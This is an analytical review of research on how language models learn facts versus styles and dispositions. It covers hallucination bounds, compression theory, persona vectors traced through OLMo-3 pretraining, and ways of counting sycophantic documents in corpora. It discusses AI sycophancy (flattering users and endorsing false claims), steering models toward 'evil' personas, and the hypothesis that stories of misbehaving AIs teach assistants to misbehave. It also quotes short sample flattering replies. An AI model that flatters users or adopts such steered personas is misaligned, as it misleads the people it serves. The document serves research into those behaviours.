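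A factual test measures both whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can retrieve it. The model needs exposures to each fact to store it, but it can learn to retrieve facts from a few examples, even false ones, about other things. The usual view is that models learn styles this way too. Some of the apparent difficulty of teaching facts may be a failure to teach retrieval in general.

It's hard to say how much of the 11% score this explains. Gemini 1.5 Pro has had far more training in answering questions than a small Pythia model. The gap was already narrower in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which, after training on statements alone, answered 60.3% of the prompts that began with a dash. The models that Zhao and colleagues trained on articles also did badly at completing articles, so an unfamiliar form of question can't be the whole explanation.

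The result suggests counting the training documents for a disposition across all subjects. If a habit of agreeing with users transfers the way retrieval did, training on a reply that gives in to a user about chess could also make the model more likely to give in about Dante. Counting only documents about one subject would then miss most of the relevant training.

### Styles the model had already met

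All of these experiments started with models already trained on an enormous amount of text. Before Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini, its training data presumably included many examples of sarcasm, flattery and formal prose, but it could not have included the 2024 heat index in Iba. The tone experiment therefore tested how easily a model adopts a familiar style, while the article experiment tested how easily it learns an unfamiliar fact. This imbalance is clearer when the results are combined with those of Gekhman and colleagues.

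| | Familiar from pretraining | New in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Learned quickly | Learned slowly, with more errors on other questions |
| Style | Ten tones, 96.3% identified | Not tested |

Styles and facts give similar results when the model has already seen them in pretraining. These experiments don't include a style that is new to the model. To test one, researchers would need a style that no pretraining document follows, perhaps one with arbitrary rules about word order or how to address the user. A model might need far more than 600 examples to learn it.

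The estimate of 5 bits has the same limitation. It measures only the information needed to select sarcasm from styles the model can already produce, and describing sarcasm to a model that had never been trained on it would take many more bits. Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis also assumes that the model learned the available formats in pretraining and that fine-tuning selects among them. A few hundred conversations can be enough to make a model sarcastic by default, but that number doesn't measure how many pretraining documents the model needed before it could write sarcastically at all.

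## Theories of why rare facts and shared styles are learned differently

Statistical theories of learning give some guidance on how many pretraining documents a style or a fact requires, because they describe when one training example helps with another. Knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out a stranger's, but someone who has read a few hundred encyclopaedia entries can guess how the next one will begin.

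### Why a learner has to memorize rare examples

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) set out to explain why the most accurate image classifiers fit nearly all of their training examples, including odd and mislabelled ones. He treats each class of image as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures labelled "bird", for example, show many species from many angles. A few of these subpopulations are common and many are rare.

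In a training set of *n* examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. If such a group is so rare that another member will almost never appear, memorizing its example gains nothing, but if the group makes up about 1/*n* of all examples, memorizing the label improves accuracy on the whole group. The learner can't distinguish these cases from one example, so it has to memorize both kinds. In Feldman's numerical example, 50,000 samples are drawn from 50,000 possible items, and the *i*-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the samples are the only one of their item, and a learner that doesn't fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

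Feldman also defines how far a learner has memorized the label of a single example *i*:

memorization of *i* = P(correct on *i* after training with it) − P(correct on *i* after training without it).

In text, a fact that appears in only one document can score close to 1, while the style of one encyclopaedia article scores close to 0 because the model can learn the same style from the other articles. Feldman similarly argues that a learner doesn't need to memorize the wrong label on a mislabelled image if the training set contains many other examples from the same group, because it can infer the right label from those.

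### Facts that appear exactly once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, apply related reasoning to models that generate text. They distinguish arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, from systematic ones, such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can get right by learning a rule. Their result concerns arbitrary facts and calibrated models, which give statements probabilities that match how often such statements occur in real text.

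Suppose that 20% of new statements about birthdays concern people who are absent from the training data. A calibrated model gives unseen statements about 20% of its probability. The training data doesn't show which unseen statements are true, and nearly all the possible ones are false, so about 20% of the birthday statements the model generates are false. The developer can estimate this rate from the training data alone, using a method that Alan Turing devised. The share of training statements that appear exactly once approximates the chance that the next statement will be new.

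Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

*N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the number of prompts answered exactly once in the training data, divided by *N*. *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers any prompt has, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model is.

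For example, suppose 100 million training examples each give someone's birthday, and 20 million people appear only once. Then *s* is 0.2. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore get at least 18.0% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can have an error rate close to *s*, here at most 20.1%. The lower bound is informative only with a lot of data. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 0.9, so the bound falls below zero.

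The proof relies on several assumptions:

- each prompt's correct answer is random and unrelated to the answers to other prompts;
- the training data contains no errors;
- there is only one way to write each fact;
- users' prompts follow the same distribution as the training prompts.

Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when the training data contains mistakes, facts have several wordings or prompts differ from the training data. Patterns in the facts would reduce errors. Kalai and Vempala point out that a model might make fewer errors about lunches if many people ate predictably, because it could learn their habits. A disposition links a speaker's replies in different conversations, much as a habit links a person's lunches on different days.

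A model can also fall below the bound if it is not calibrated. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports fewer false statements after deliberately shifting a model's probability towards facts it had learned well. The bound therefore applies more to base models than to finished assistants.

The unavoidable errors in Kalai and Vempala's result are about facts missing from the training data. The number of facts seen once only indicates how many are missing, and an ideal learner could recall a fact after one exposure. Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear more than once. Yet BLOOM correctly answered only about a quarter of the trivia questions that had around ten relevant training documents. Missing evidence can't explain that failure, though limited capacity or forgetting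 could.

### Wording first, then facts in order of frequency

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory that takes model capacity into account. It treats training as compression, since text takes fewer bits to encode when a model predicts it well. A model with limited capacity compresses the corpus best by storing the patterns that save the most bits overall. The theory therefore predicts that models learn grammar and common phrasing first, because these recur everywhere, then widely repeated facts, and then rarer ones.

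The Syntax-Knowledge model generates an imaginary corpus sentence by sentence. For each sentence, it first picks either a new fact or one that has already appeared, and the more often a fact has appeared, the more likely it is to be picked again. This produces a few very common facts and an unlimited number of rare ones. The fact then determines which of *n*ₛ wording patterns the sentence uses. For instance, a sentence about an animal uses a different pattern from one about a person's birth. The number of patterns stays fixed as the corpus grows.

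For a corpus of *N* sentences, Pan and colleagues prove that the best possible learner's average excess loss per sentence is at most on the order of

*d*ₖ / *N*^(1−α) + *n*ₛ × *d*ₛ / *N*,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Excess loss is the part of the loss that comes from not yet knowing how the corpus was made. The first term is for facts and the second is for wording. *d*ₖ is the number of parameters needed to describe one cluster of related facts, and *d*ₛ is the number needed for one wording pattern. α lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when more of the corpus consists of rare facts.

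The wording term shrinks quickly because the patterns take a fixed amount of learning, which is spread over more sentences as the corpus grows. The amount of learning needed for facts keeps growing, because the number of distinct clusters grows roughly as *N*^α. Pan and colleagues estimate a frequency distribution from experiments on educational web text, and it corresponds to an α of about 0.67 to 0.74. If α is 2/3, a corpus with 1,000 times as many sentences contains about 100 times as many clusters of facts. The fact term then falls by a factor of 10 and the wording term by a factor of 1,000.

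The same reasoning suggests why fine-tuning can quickly change the format of a model's output. If the fine-tuning examples present familiar facts in a new format, the excess loss due to the format falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. Pan and colleagues describe this derivation as somewhat heuristic. They recommend teaching new facts in a familiar format, so that the model doesn't have to learn both at once.

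#### A cutoff for rare facts

Pan and colleagues separately analysed how a model of fixed capacity should divide its memory between facts, and found that it should give none to facts below a certain frequency. In their experiments with invented biographies, a model with 7.2 million parameters consistently got facts wrong if they occurred fewer than 508 times, no matter how many passes it made over the data. Larger models had lower cutoffs. The theory resembles the one behind Gu and colleagues' critical share, and the 508 cutoff is likewise specific to one small model and dataset.

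Pan and colleagues found that, during training, the loss first fell for facts of every frequency, which they attribute to the model learning the sentence forms. The loss then fell faster for common facts, and later for rare ones.

These results support the account of facts better than they support the account of style. Pan and colleagues assume that the number of wording patterns is fixed, and the fast rate of learning follows from that assumption. Real corpora probably have a long tail of styles too, such as the conventions of a single fan-fiction archive. If larger corpora keep adding new styles, rare styles should behave much like rare facts. Li similarly separates the parameters that store facts from those that handle procedures and language, and he groups register with language. He argues that better training can fit language and procedures into fewer parameters but can't do the same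 for facts, though his test measured only the facts.

### Pooling evidence across documents

All of these theories depend on whether one document provides evidence about what another contains. If each of 1,000 unrelated facts needs 100 exposures, the model needs 100,000 exposures in total, because reading about Dante's birthplace doesn't reduce the number needed for anyone else's. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same linear growth for facts that have no structure in common. But 100,000 documents in one style all provide evidence about that style, and the model can combine it.

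A simplified calculation shows how precise pooled evidence can be. Suppose a disposition is a single number, the probability that a reply flatters the user, and that 1,000 out of 10,000 relevant documents contain flattery. The estimated rate is 10%, with a standard error of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000) = 0.003,

or 0.3 percentage points. A real model doesn't calculate a rate this way, and documents from the same forum are not independent, so the true uncertainty would be larger.

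In this example, deleting 1,000 documents at random leaves the estimate at about 10% and barely changes its precision, but deleting the 1,000 flattering documents reduces it to zero. A trait can therefore come entirely from a specific set of documents even though removing any one of them has almost no effect. The other 9,000 documents also affect the estimate, since deleting 5,000 of them raises it to 20%.

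#### One trait or many habits

The calculation assumes that flattery is a single habit. A model might instead learn separate habits for praising poems, giving in on factual questions and echoing political opinions. The table divides the same 10,000 documents equally between different numbers of habits, each with a true rate of 10%.

| Separate habits | Documents per habit | Standard error of each rate |
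|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.5 points |

With 1,000 habits, the uncertainty is almost as large as the rate, and most of the advantage over facts disappears. The wording term in Pan and colleagues' formula behaves similarly because it grows in proportion to the number of separate patterns.

Most dispositions probably fall between these extremes. Even grammar, which is about as widely shared as a pattern can be, does not transfer perfectly. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found that models were much worse at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones when the sentences used rare words. Facts are not completely separate either. Models can learn a way of retrieving facts that works for all of them, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare items can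 help a model handle new combinations of them.

#### Common overall, rare where it matters

A model also learns different rates for different contexts. Suppose 2,000 of the documents are customer-service chats, with flattery in 30% of them, and 8,000 are tutoring sessions, with flattery in 5%. The overall rate is 10%, but a model that recognises the context should flatter in 30% of customer-service chats and 5% of tutoring sessions.

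Some contexts may appear in very few documents. If only 20 documents show someone responding to a user who is wrong about a medicine's dose, and 10% of those responses are flattering, the estimated rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, however much flattery the rest of the corpus contains. The model then has to rely on similar contexts, perhaps customer-service chats or tutoring sessions, and the theories don't specify which. The total number of flattering documents in the corpus could therefore be a poor guide to how often the model flatters users in the situation a developer cares about.

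### Three predictions for dispositions

If models pool evidence about a disposition, that disposition should transfer to situations that no training document describes. For example, researchers could add documents in which people receive excessive praise for their poems to a corpus with nothing about praise for business plans. A model that pools the evidence would become more flattering about both, while a model that learns a separate habit for each would become more flattering only about poems. Partial pooling would have a larger effect on short stories, which are more like poems, than on business plans. Unrelated facts should show no such transfer, because extra documents about Dante's birthplace contain no information about another poet's.

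Common traits should also appear early in pretraining, before most rare facts. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds this order among individual tokens, with models learning frequent ones sooner on average. The complexity of the evidence can also affect timing. In the controlled languages used in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), models could recognise some facts only from more complex patterns of words. They needed 1.75 to 2.86 times as many training steps to learn these as to learn otherwise matched facts with simpler evidence. Politeness often shows in a single phrase, whereas recognising sycophancy requires comparing a user's claim, the truth and the reply. Politeness should therefore appear first if the two traits are equally common. Researchers can test this prediction on checkpoints saved during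 pretraining.

Once there are enough documents to estimate how common a trait is in a given context, a base model should show the trait at about that rate by default. If flattery appears in 10% of relevant exchanges, going from 10,000 exchanges to 100,000 should leave the model's rate at about 10%. In the BLOOM results, by contrast, ten times as many relevant documents raised accuracy on a fact by about ten points. Adding candid replies to the same kinds of request should lower the rate of flattery, while adding unrelated pages should make little difference unless they use up the model's capacity or cause forgetting.

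This prediction is weaker for an assistant that has been through post-training. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning. Post-training could likewise make flattery much more or less common than it was in the pretraining corpus.

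## When representations of facts and personas appear during pretraining

Developers of open models often save checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters at intermediate points in training. Researchers can run the same test on each checkpoint to find out when the model first passes. If the model fails after 8 billion tokens and passes after 13 billion, it probably acquired the ability in between, although a more sensitive test might have detected the ability sooner. Checkpoints can therefore show whether common traits appear before most rare facts, as the compression theory predicts. To relate this timing to document counts, researchers also need to know how much relevant text the model had trained on by each checkpoint.

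### From word frequency to context

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tracked how models predict ordinary words. They tested 1,418 model checkpoints, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on English sentences absent from the training data. They tried to predict the models' log probabilities from three simple measurements: how common a word is, how often it follows the four words before it (its 5-gram probability), and how close its meaning is to the rest of the context.

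All the models went through the same phases. They first favoured common words, then moved towards words that often follow the preceding few, and then changed more slowly. The three measurements explained the most variation in a model's predictions, between 86% and 98% depending on the model, during a brief stage early in training when the predictions mostly followed word frequency. The share they explained then fell but stayed above half.

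A model at that early stage could hardly be sycophantic, because word frequencies don't depend on what the user has claimed. Some polite phrases fit within five words, so a model could learn them sooner. The early phases may be over quickly, since even the smallest training runs, which used about 2 billion tokens, went through all of them.

### Facts and a threshold count

For facts, the date of arrival depends closely on the count. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* examines relations such as the one between musicians and their instruments. The researchers looked for a single formula,

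*o* ≈ *W* × *s* + *b*,

that converts the model's hidden state for any musician, *s*, into the hidden state that produces the instrument, *o*. The grid of numbers *W* and the list *b* are the same for every musician. To test a formula, the researchers used it to edit the hidden state for Miles Davis, for example, and checked whether the model now answered "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The score is the fraction of such edits that work.

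They tested 24 relations at eight checkpoints of two OLMo models, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and in the finished GPT-J model. For OLMo, they also counted how often each pair of names had appeared together in the sequences the model had trained on so far. Scores were typically above 0.9 once the average pair in a relation had appeared together often enough:

- about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo;
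- about 2,000 times for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters;
- about 4,000 times for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo.

In the OLMo models, it made little difference whether a relation's average pair reached 1,000 appearances early or late in pretraining. A pair that appears once every 41 million tokens reaches that count at the first checkpoint, while one that is 50 times rarer reaches it only at about 2 trillion tokens.

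A model can still know facts that fall below the threshold. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet the larger OLMo named the right constellation 84% of the time. The formula worked for only 44% of the edits, so the model must have been retrieving many of these facts another way. The threshold is also an average over a whole relation, so it doesn't give the number of documents needed for any one fact.

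The researchers then reversed the calculation to estimate counts from the formula's scores. For relations not used to fit the formula, about 70% of their estimates for single names were within a factor of ten of the true count. Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but they estimated 5,826 when they asked about Prince William's mother and 131 when they asked about Prince Harry's.

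A similar method for dispositions would be useful because it could estimate exposure from the model alone. But the study covers only facts, partly because other associations are harder to count. For instance, models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" does not lead to the word "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris".

### How to extract a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in a model's hidden states that strengthens a trait when researchers add it during generation. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 for models that follow instructions. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it to base models, using four steps:

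1. They wrote contrasting descriptions of a character called Alex. For the trait "evil", one description says that he intends to cause harm and the other that he has a strong ethical compass.
2. After each description, they gave the start of a situation, such as Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet, and had the model continue the text. They used 20 situations and five versions of each description.
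3. Another language model scored the continuations from 0 to 100 for coherence and for whether they showed the intended character. The researchers kept those that scored above 50 on both.
4. They averaged the hidden states at one layer over the remaining evil continuations, did the same for the harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first.

The result is the persona vector *v*. To steer the model, they changed each hidden state *h* at that layer to

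*h* + *c* × μ × *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where ‖*v*‖ is the length of the vector and μ is the typical length of a hidden state. With *c* = 0.5, the addition is half as long as a typical hidden state. A negative *c* weakens the trait, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests as a possible remedy for unwanted changes caused by fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured the effect on 20 new situations, this time with no description of Alex's character.

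### Four traits in OLMo-3

The experiment tested four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. After 4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens, the model's continuations were incoherent or didn't show the trait, so they couldn't be used to build a vector. After 12.6 billion tokens, within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the method worked for every trait except humour. Random directions of the same strength and vectors made from the same continuations with shuffled labels had almost no effect.

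The table shows how many points steering added to the trait score. "Finished assistant" means OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the model after all of its post-training.

| Trait | Early vector, same checkpoint | Final vector, final base model | Early vector, finished assistant | Final vector, finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +9.7 | +16.5 | +0.1 | +11.3 |
| Sycophantic | +12.1 | +16.2 | +4.7 | +7.1 |
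| Impolite | +16.9 | +38.1 | +0.8 (not significant) | +9.6 |
| Humorous | No vector | +5.3 | No vector | +1.2 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that the evil vector reaches its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humour barely emerges by the end of pretraining. The figures for evil are too noisy to tell when its effect levelled off. The effect was 9.7 points at 12.6 billion tokens, 20.4 at 29.4 billion and 10.0 at 126 billion, with no clear trend afterwards. Humour was harder to steer in OLMo-3, but they used a smaller coefficient for it (0.3 instead of 0.5), which may explain some of the difference. Humour was easier to steer in Apertus-8B, the other model they studied.

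The researchers also say that the traits emerge in order of how common and simple they are in the pretraining text, and they describe evil as ubiquitous online. They didn't measure how common any of the four traits was in the corpus, so this explanation is a guess. Jokes are also common on the web, so if humour does emerge late, its difficulty is the more likely reason, which the researchers also mention.

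The vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy became available at the same checkpoint, so the results can't show whether politeness appears before sycophancy. The impoliteness vector was more reliable, with a statistically significant effect at all 15 checkpoints where it was available, compared with 11 of 15 for the sycophancy vector.

It's also doubtful that the early sycophancy vector captures agreement with a mistaken person. Moskvoretskii and colleagues give two examples of steered text from the 21-billion-token checkpoint. In one, a manager asks Alex whether a new process is an improvement when it clearly isn't. The steered continuation says Alex "would be told that it was", and everyone in the office is happy and loves him. The judge gave this 79 out of 100 for sycophancy, although Alex never flatters anyone. In the other example, Alex also receives praise instead of giving it. The vector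 may have added a gushing tone at that stage, which is closer to a style than to a disposition. People agreed with the judge on sycophancy at least 90% of the time, but only when comparing pairs of texts that the judge had scored very differently.

#### One direction or several

For evil, the researchers also extracted vectors from dialogue and from short stories in the final base model. Each vector made the model more evil in the other kinds of text too, as one would expect if the model pools what it learns about a trait across genres. For example, the vector from stories raised the evil score in dialogue by 25.5 points.

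The pooling seems to be partial, though. The similarity between the vectors was below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The vectors also produced different kinds of evil, with more harm in the name of a moral cause when the vector came from dialogue. A count of all "evil" documents would therefore combine several things that the model represents somewhat differently.

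### What an early date says about the count

A trait that appears within the first 0.22% of pretraining may still have needed many documents, because that fraction contains 12.6 billion tokens. Suppose a trait needed 1,000 documents, by analogy with the threshold for facts in the larger OLMo. The model would have seen that many by this checkpoint if the trait appeared once every 12.6 million tokens, or about once in every hundred novels. If the trait needed 100,000 documents, it would have to appear about once per novel.

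A trait's early appearance is therefore compatible with both accounts of dispositions. The model might have needed a definite number of documents about cruel people and seen them early in training, or it might have learned cruelty from small cues in a much larger number of documents. The timing only sets an upper limit, because the model can't have needed more relevant text than the first 12.6 billion tokens contained. Quantifying that limit would require counting how often the trait appears in those tokens.

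The limit is much looser for Apertus because its earliest available checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, 1.4% of its pretraining. Vectors could already steer the model towards evil and impoliteness at that point, and might have been able to do so long before.

### From many characters to one assistant

Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that vectors from early pretraining still steer the finished assistant, and conclude that post-training adjusts how strongly a persona shows without rebuilding it. For OLMo-3, the table supports this much better for sycophancy than for the other traits. The early evil vector had a statistically significant effect on the assistant, but only of a tenth of a point out of 100. Impoliteness vectors had no significant effect until about 3 trillion tokens, roughly halfway through pretraining. The earliest vectors had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final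 ones. A rough version of each vector appears early, but for evil and impoliteness, most of the effect on the assistant develops later.

The vectors from the end of pretraining work, which fits the account that post-training selects the Assistant from many characters learned in pretraining. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns these characters because it has to represent people's goals, habits and personalities to predict a forum thread or a novel. They don't claim the idea as their own, but they collect evidence for it, including earlier studies that found internal features that respond to human sycophancy in pretraining text and make the Assistant sycophantic when researchers strengthen them.

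In a strict version of this account, each post-training example is evidence about which character the Assistant is. Suppose pretraining leaves the model with a 1% probability that the Assistant is a flatterer, and each example is twice as likely to come from a flatterer as from a candid speaker. The odds start at 1 to 99 and double with each example, so after ten examples the probability is about 91%. If the starting probability were 10%, ten examples would raise it to about 99%. Fewer than four extra examples would make up for the tenfold difference in starting probability.

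If post-training works like this, the number of flattering documents in pretraining matters mainly because it affects whether the model can represent a flatterer at all. The calculation treats every example as independent evidence, but similar conversations are not independent. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is probably somewhat too strong, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the broader account explains. Researchers may find representations that survive from pretraining easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence for that account look stronger than it is.

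### A trait the model can represent but rarely shows

Steering shows that a model can represent a trait and that the representation can affect its output, but not how often the model displays the trait without steering. For example, when the prompt described Alex as evil or as harmless, 72% of the resulting pairs of continuations from the final OLMo-3 base model were coherent and in character. When the prompt didn't describe him, the average score for evil was 1.5 out of 100, and steering raised it by about 11 points.

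A vector's strength is also a poor guide to how well the model can express a trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors from checkpoints that rarely produced a trait when asked could steer as strongly as vectors from later checkpoints. A more direct test of the default would be to run the neutral situations at every checkpoint without steering, and compare the scores with how people behave in similar situations in the text the model had trained on by that point.

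## Measuring how often a disposition is expressed in a corpus

To test whether a disposition depends on how many training documents express it, researchers first have to count those documents. They can find documents about a fact linking Dante to Florence by searching for both names, but no pair of names identifies sycophantic text. A text can also discuss sycophancy at length without being sycophantic.

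### Showing, describing, quoting and condemning

A text can involve sycophancy in at least four ways:

- It can show it. Someone claims that Dante came from Rome, and the reply is "You're quite right, and how perceptive of you to notice."
- It can describe it: "The courtier agreed with everything the duke said."
- It can quote it: "According to the transcript, the chatbot answered, 'Your plan to live on lottery winnings is brilliant.'"
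- It can condemn it: "An editor who praises every draft is no use to a writer."

A flattering chatbot transcript quoted in a news report contains the same kind of words as a real flattering reply, and next-token prediction trains the model on both. But the surrounding text differs, so the model might learn only that news reports about chatbots contain flattery. If the report condemns sycophancy, training on it might make the model less sycophantic, or it might teach the model that flattery is common.

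Descriptions can't simply be left out of the count either. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model trained on many accounts of misbehaving AIs will learn to predict misbehaviour from an AI assistant, and will then misbehave when it plays one. If so, a document can strengthen a disposition without showing anyone act on it in conversation.

The reply can't be judged alone either, since "You're quite right" would be correct after a true claim about Florence. The unit of counting also matters. A novel with one fawning servant and a forum thread with 200 flattering replies each count as one document, but the thread gives the model far more examples of flattery to learn from.

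### Keyword lists

Searching for words is the method that takes the fewest resources. Tice and colleagues wanted to pretrain a model on text that rarely discussed AI, so they wrote a two-stage blocklist. The first stage covered general discussion of AI, and the second covered intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, mentioned in a negative tone. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, which totalled 500 billion tokens, and 7.88% of the midtraining data.

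These percentages measure how common a topic is. A chatbot review and a story about a murderous robot could both be counted, whether or not the text shows an AI doing anything wrong. Overcounting did little harm here, because the researchers replaced the flagged documents with others from the same corpus. But someone who wants to know how many documents show an AI deceiving people can use the 9.30% only as a rough upper limit.

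A word list would work even less well for sycophancy. Searching for "sycophant" would find descriptions of sycophants and complaints about them, and searching for "great question" would find sincere compliments along with flattery.

### Classifiers and rare traits

A trained classifier can use more of the text than a word list can. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used a safety classifier to score each document in a 500-billion-token corpus from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). It treated documents that scored 3 or more as harmful, and these made up 5.5% of the tokens.

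They then had Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models, rescore samples of these documents. Of 975 documents that had scored 5, it confirmed only 2.7% as severe and rated 61% as benign. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, spam, source code and chemical safety sheets. It also lowered the scores of 85% of the documents that had scored 3 and 98% of those that had scored 4. If most of the flagged documents had scored 3, the share of the corpus that Claude would rate as harmful might be nearer 1% than 5.5%. This estimate leaves out any harmful documents the classifier missed, because the audit covered only flagged documents.

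#### Why most flagged documents can be wrong

A classifier can do well on a balanced test and still be wrong about most of the documents it flags if the trait is rare. Suppose that 0.1% of the documents in a corpus of one million show sycophancy. A classifier has a sensitivity of 95%, so it flags 95% of those documents, and a specificity of 98%, so it leaves 98% of the rest unflagged. It would flag 950 of the 1,000 sycophantic documents and 19,980 of the other 999,000, so only about 4.5% of the flagged documents would show sycophancy.

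| | Sycophantic | Not sycophantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 20,930 documents, about 2.1% of the corpus, which is 21 times the true prevalence. Only 950 of them, about 4.5%, are sycophantic.

Researchers who know both error rates can correct the total. If *p* is the true prevalence and *q* is the flagged share, then

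*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
= (0.02093 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1)
= 0.00093 / 0.93 = 0.001,

which is the correct 0.1%. The correction recovers the number of sycophantic documents but doesn't identify them.

The estimate also depends heavily on the specificity. If the true value is 97.9% and the researchers use 98% in the formula, they get a prevalence of 0.21%, about twice the right answer. If the true value is 98.1%, the estimate falls slightly below zero. Measuring specificity to within 0.1 points would take about 75,000 documents known to be free of sycophancy, and the result might not hold for a different kind of text.

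Checking a sample of the flagged documents by hand usually works better. The estimate is then

*p* = *q* × (fraction of flagged documents that are correct) / sensitivity
= 0.02093 × 0.0454 / 0.95 = 0.001.

With 1,000 checked documents, the estimated range for the prevalence would be about 0.07% to 0.13%, allowing for sampling error. The researchers still need to know the sensitivity, which is hard to measure because they would have to read almost 20,000 unflagged documents, on average, to find one that was missed.

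### Language-model judges

A researcher can also ask a large language model to read each document and decide whether a reply endorses a false claim, or whether the author is only reporting someone else's flattery. This is the most flexible method, but the researcher needs to check the model's judgments against human ones.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gives an idea of how much checking a judge can need. The researchers used a judge to rate short comments that another model had written about pretraining documents. Six of them reviewed 83 of the comments, and they revised the judge's prompt about 50 times to bring its ratings closer to their own. The judge eventually agreed with them on whether to accept a comment about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), rose from 0.37 to 0.55. These final figures imply that chance alone would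 have produced agreement about 56% of the time. Kappa could also differ by about 0.13 between runs of the same prompt.

Rating comments is a different task from spotting sycophancy, so these figures don't carry over directly. Still, they make 98% specificity look optimistic for a judgement people may disagree about.

Compute is the other constraint. The same researchers estimated that writing a short comment on each of 102 million documents would take 10,800 GPU-hours with the open model gpt-oss-120b and 1.7 million with the much larger Kimi K2.5. A judge that gives only a label would need less, but most research groups still lack the compute to read a whole corpus with the best available model. They can read a random sample, but at a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 100,000 documents contains only about 100 sycophantic ones.

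A compromise is to first run a classifier that takes little compute, then run the judge only on the documents it flags. If the judge had the same error rates as the classifier in the example, and its mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, about 69% of the documents that both flagged would be sycophantic. In practice the mistakes probably overlap; for example, both could wrongly flag an earnest thank-you letter.

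### Registers and the right denominator

Most web pages offer no opportunity for flattery. A model's default rate of flattery should follow the rate among replies where flattery was possible, so flattery is best measured as a share of those replies. This also reduces the base-rate problem. If 10% of 10,000 such replies are flattering, the same classifier flags 950 replies correctly and 180 wrongly, so 84% of its flags are correct.

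Register classifiers are one way to find the relevant text. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used one that assigns web documents to nine main registers and 25 narrower ones. A document can have several labels or none. They applied it to a large, lightly cleaned English web corpus, since quality filters might remove more of some registers than others.

They then trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on each of 12 registers or subtypes, for up to 100 billion tokens, and tested all the models on nine standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The table covers six of the main registers.

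| Register | Typical text | Tokens available | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 billion | Best on general knowledge and science, middling or low elsewhere |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 billion | Good on social situations, near chance on hard science questions |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements | 421 billion | Poor on every test |
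| Opinion | Reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 416 billion | Fourth best of the 12 overall, strong on common sense |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 314 billion | Clearly behind the leading registers on average |
| How-to instructions | Recipes, manuals | 100 billion | Near the top on physical reasoning, among the worst on general knowledge |

Only one of the 12 models beat the model trained on the natural mix of registers. It was trained on documents that the classifier had labelled as both instructions and informational description. The model trained only on news was one of the worst, although developers often regard news as high-quality text.

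Myntti and colleagues also combined registers. Adding opinion to a mix of instructions and descriptions raised the average score considerably, but then adding forums and transcribed speech lowered it. Every mix totalled 100 billion tokens, so a mix of four registers contained 25 billion tokens of each and a mix of six about 17 billion. Myntti and colleagues acknowledge that the forum text may have been harmful or may have replaced something more useful.

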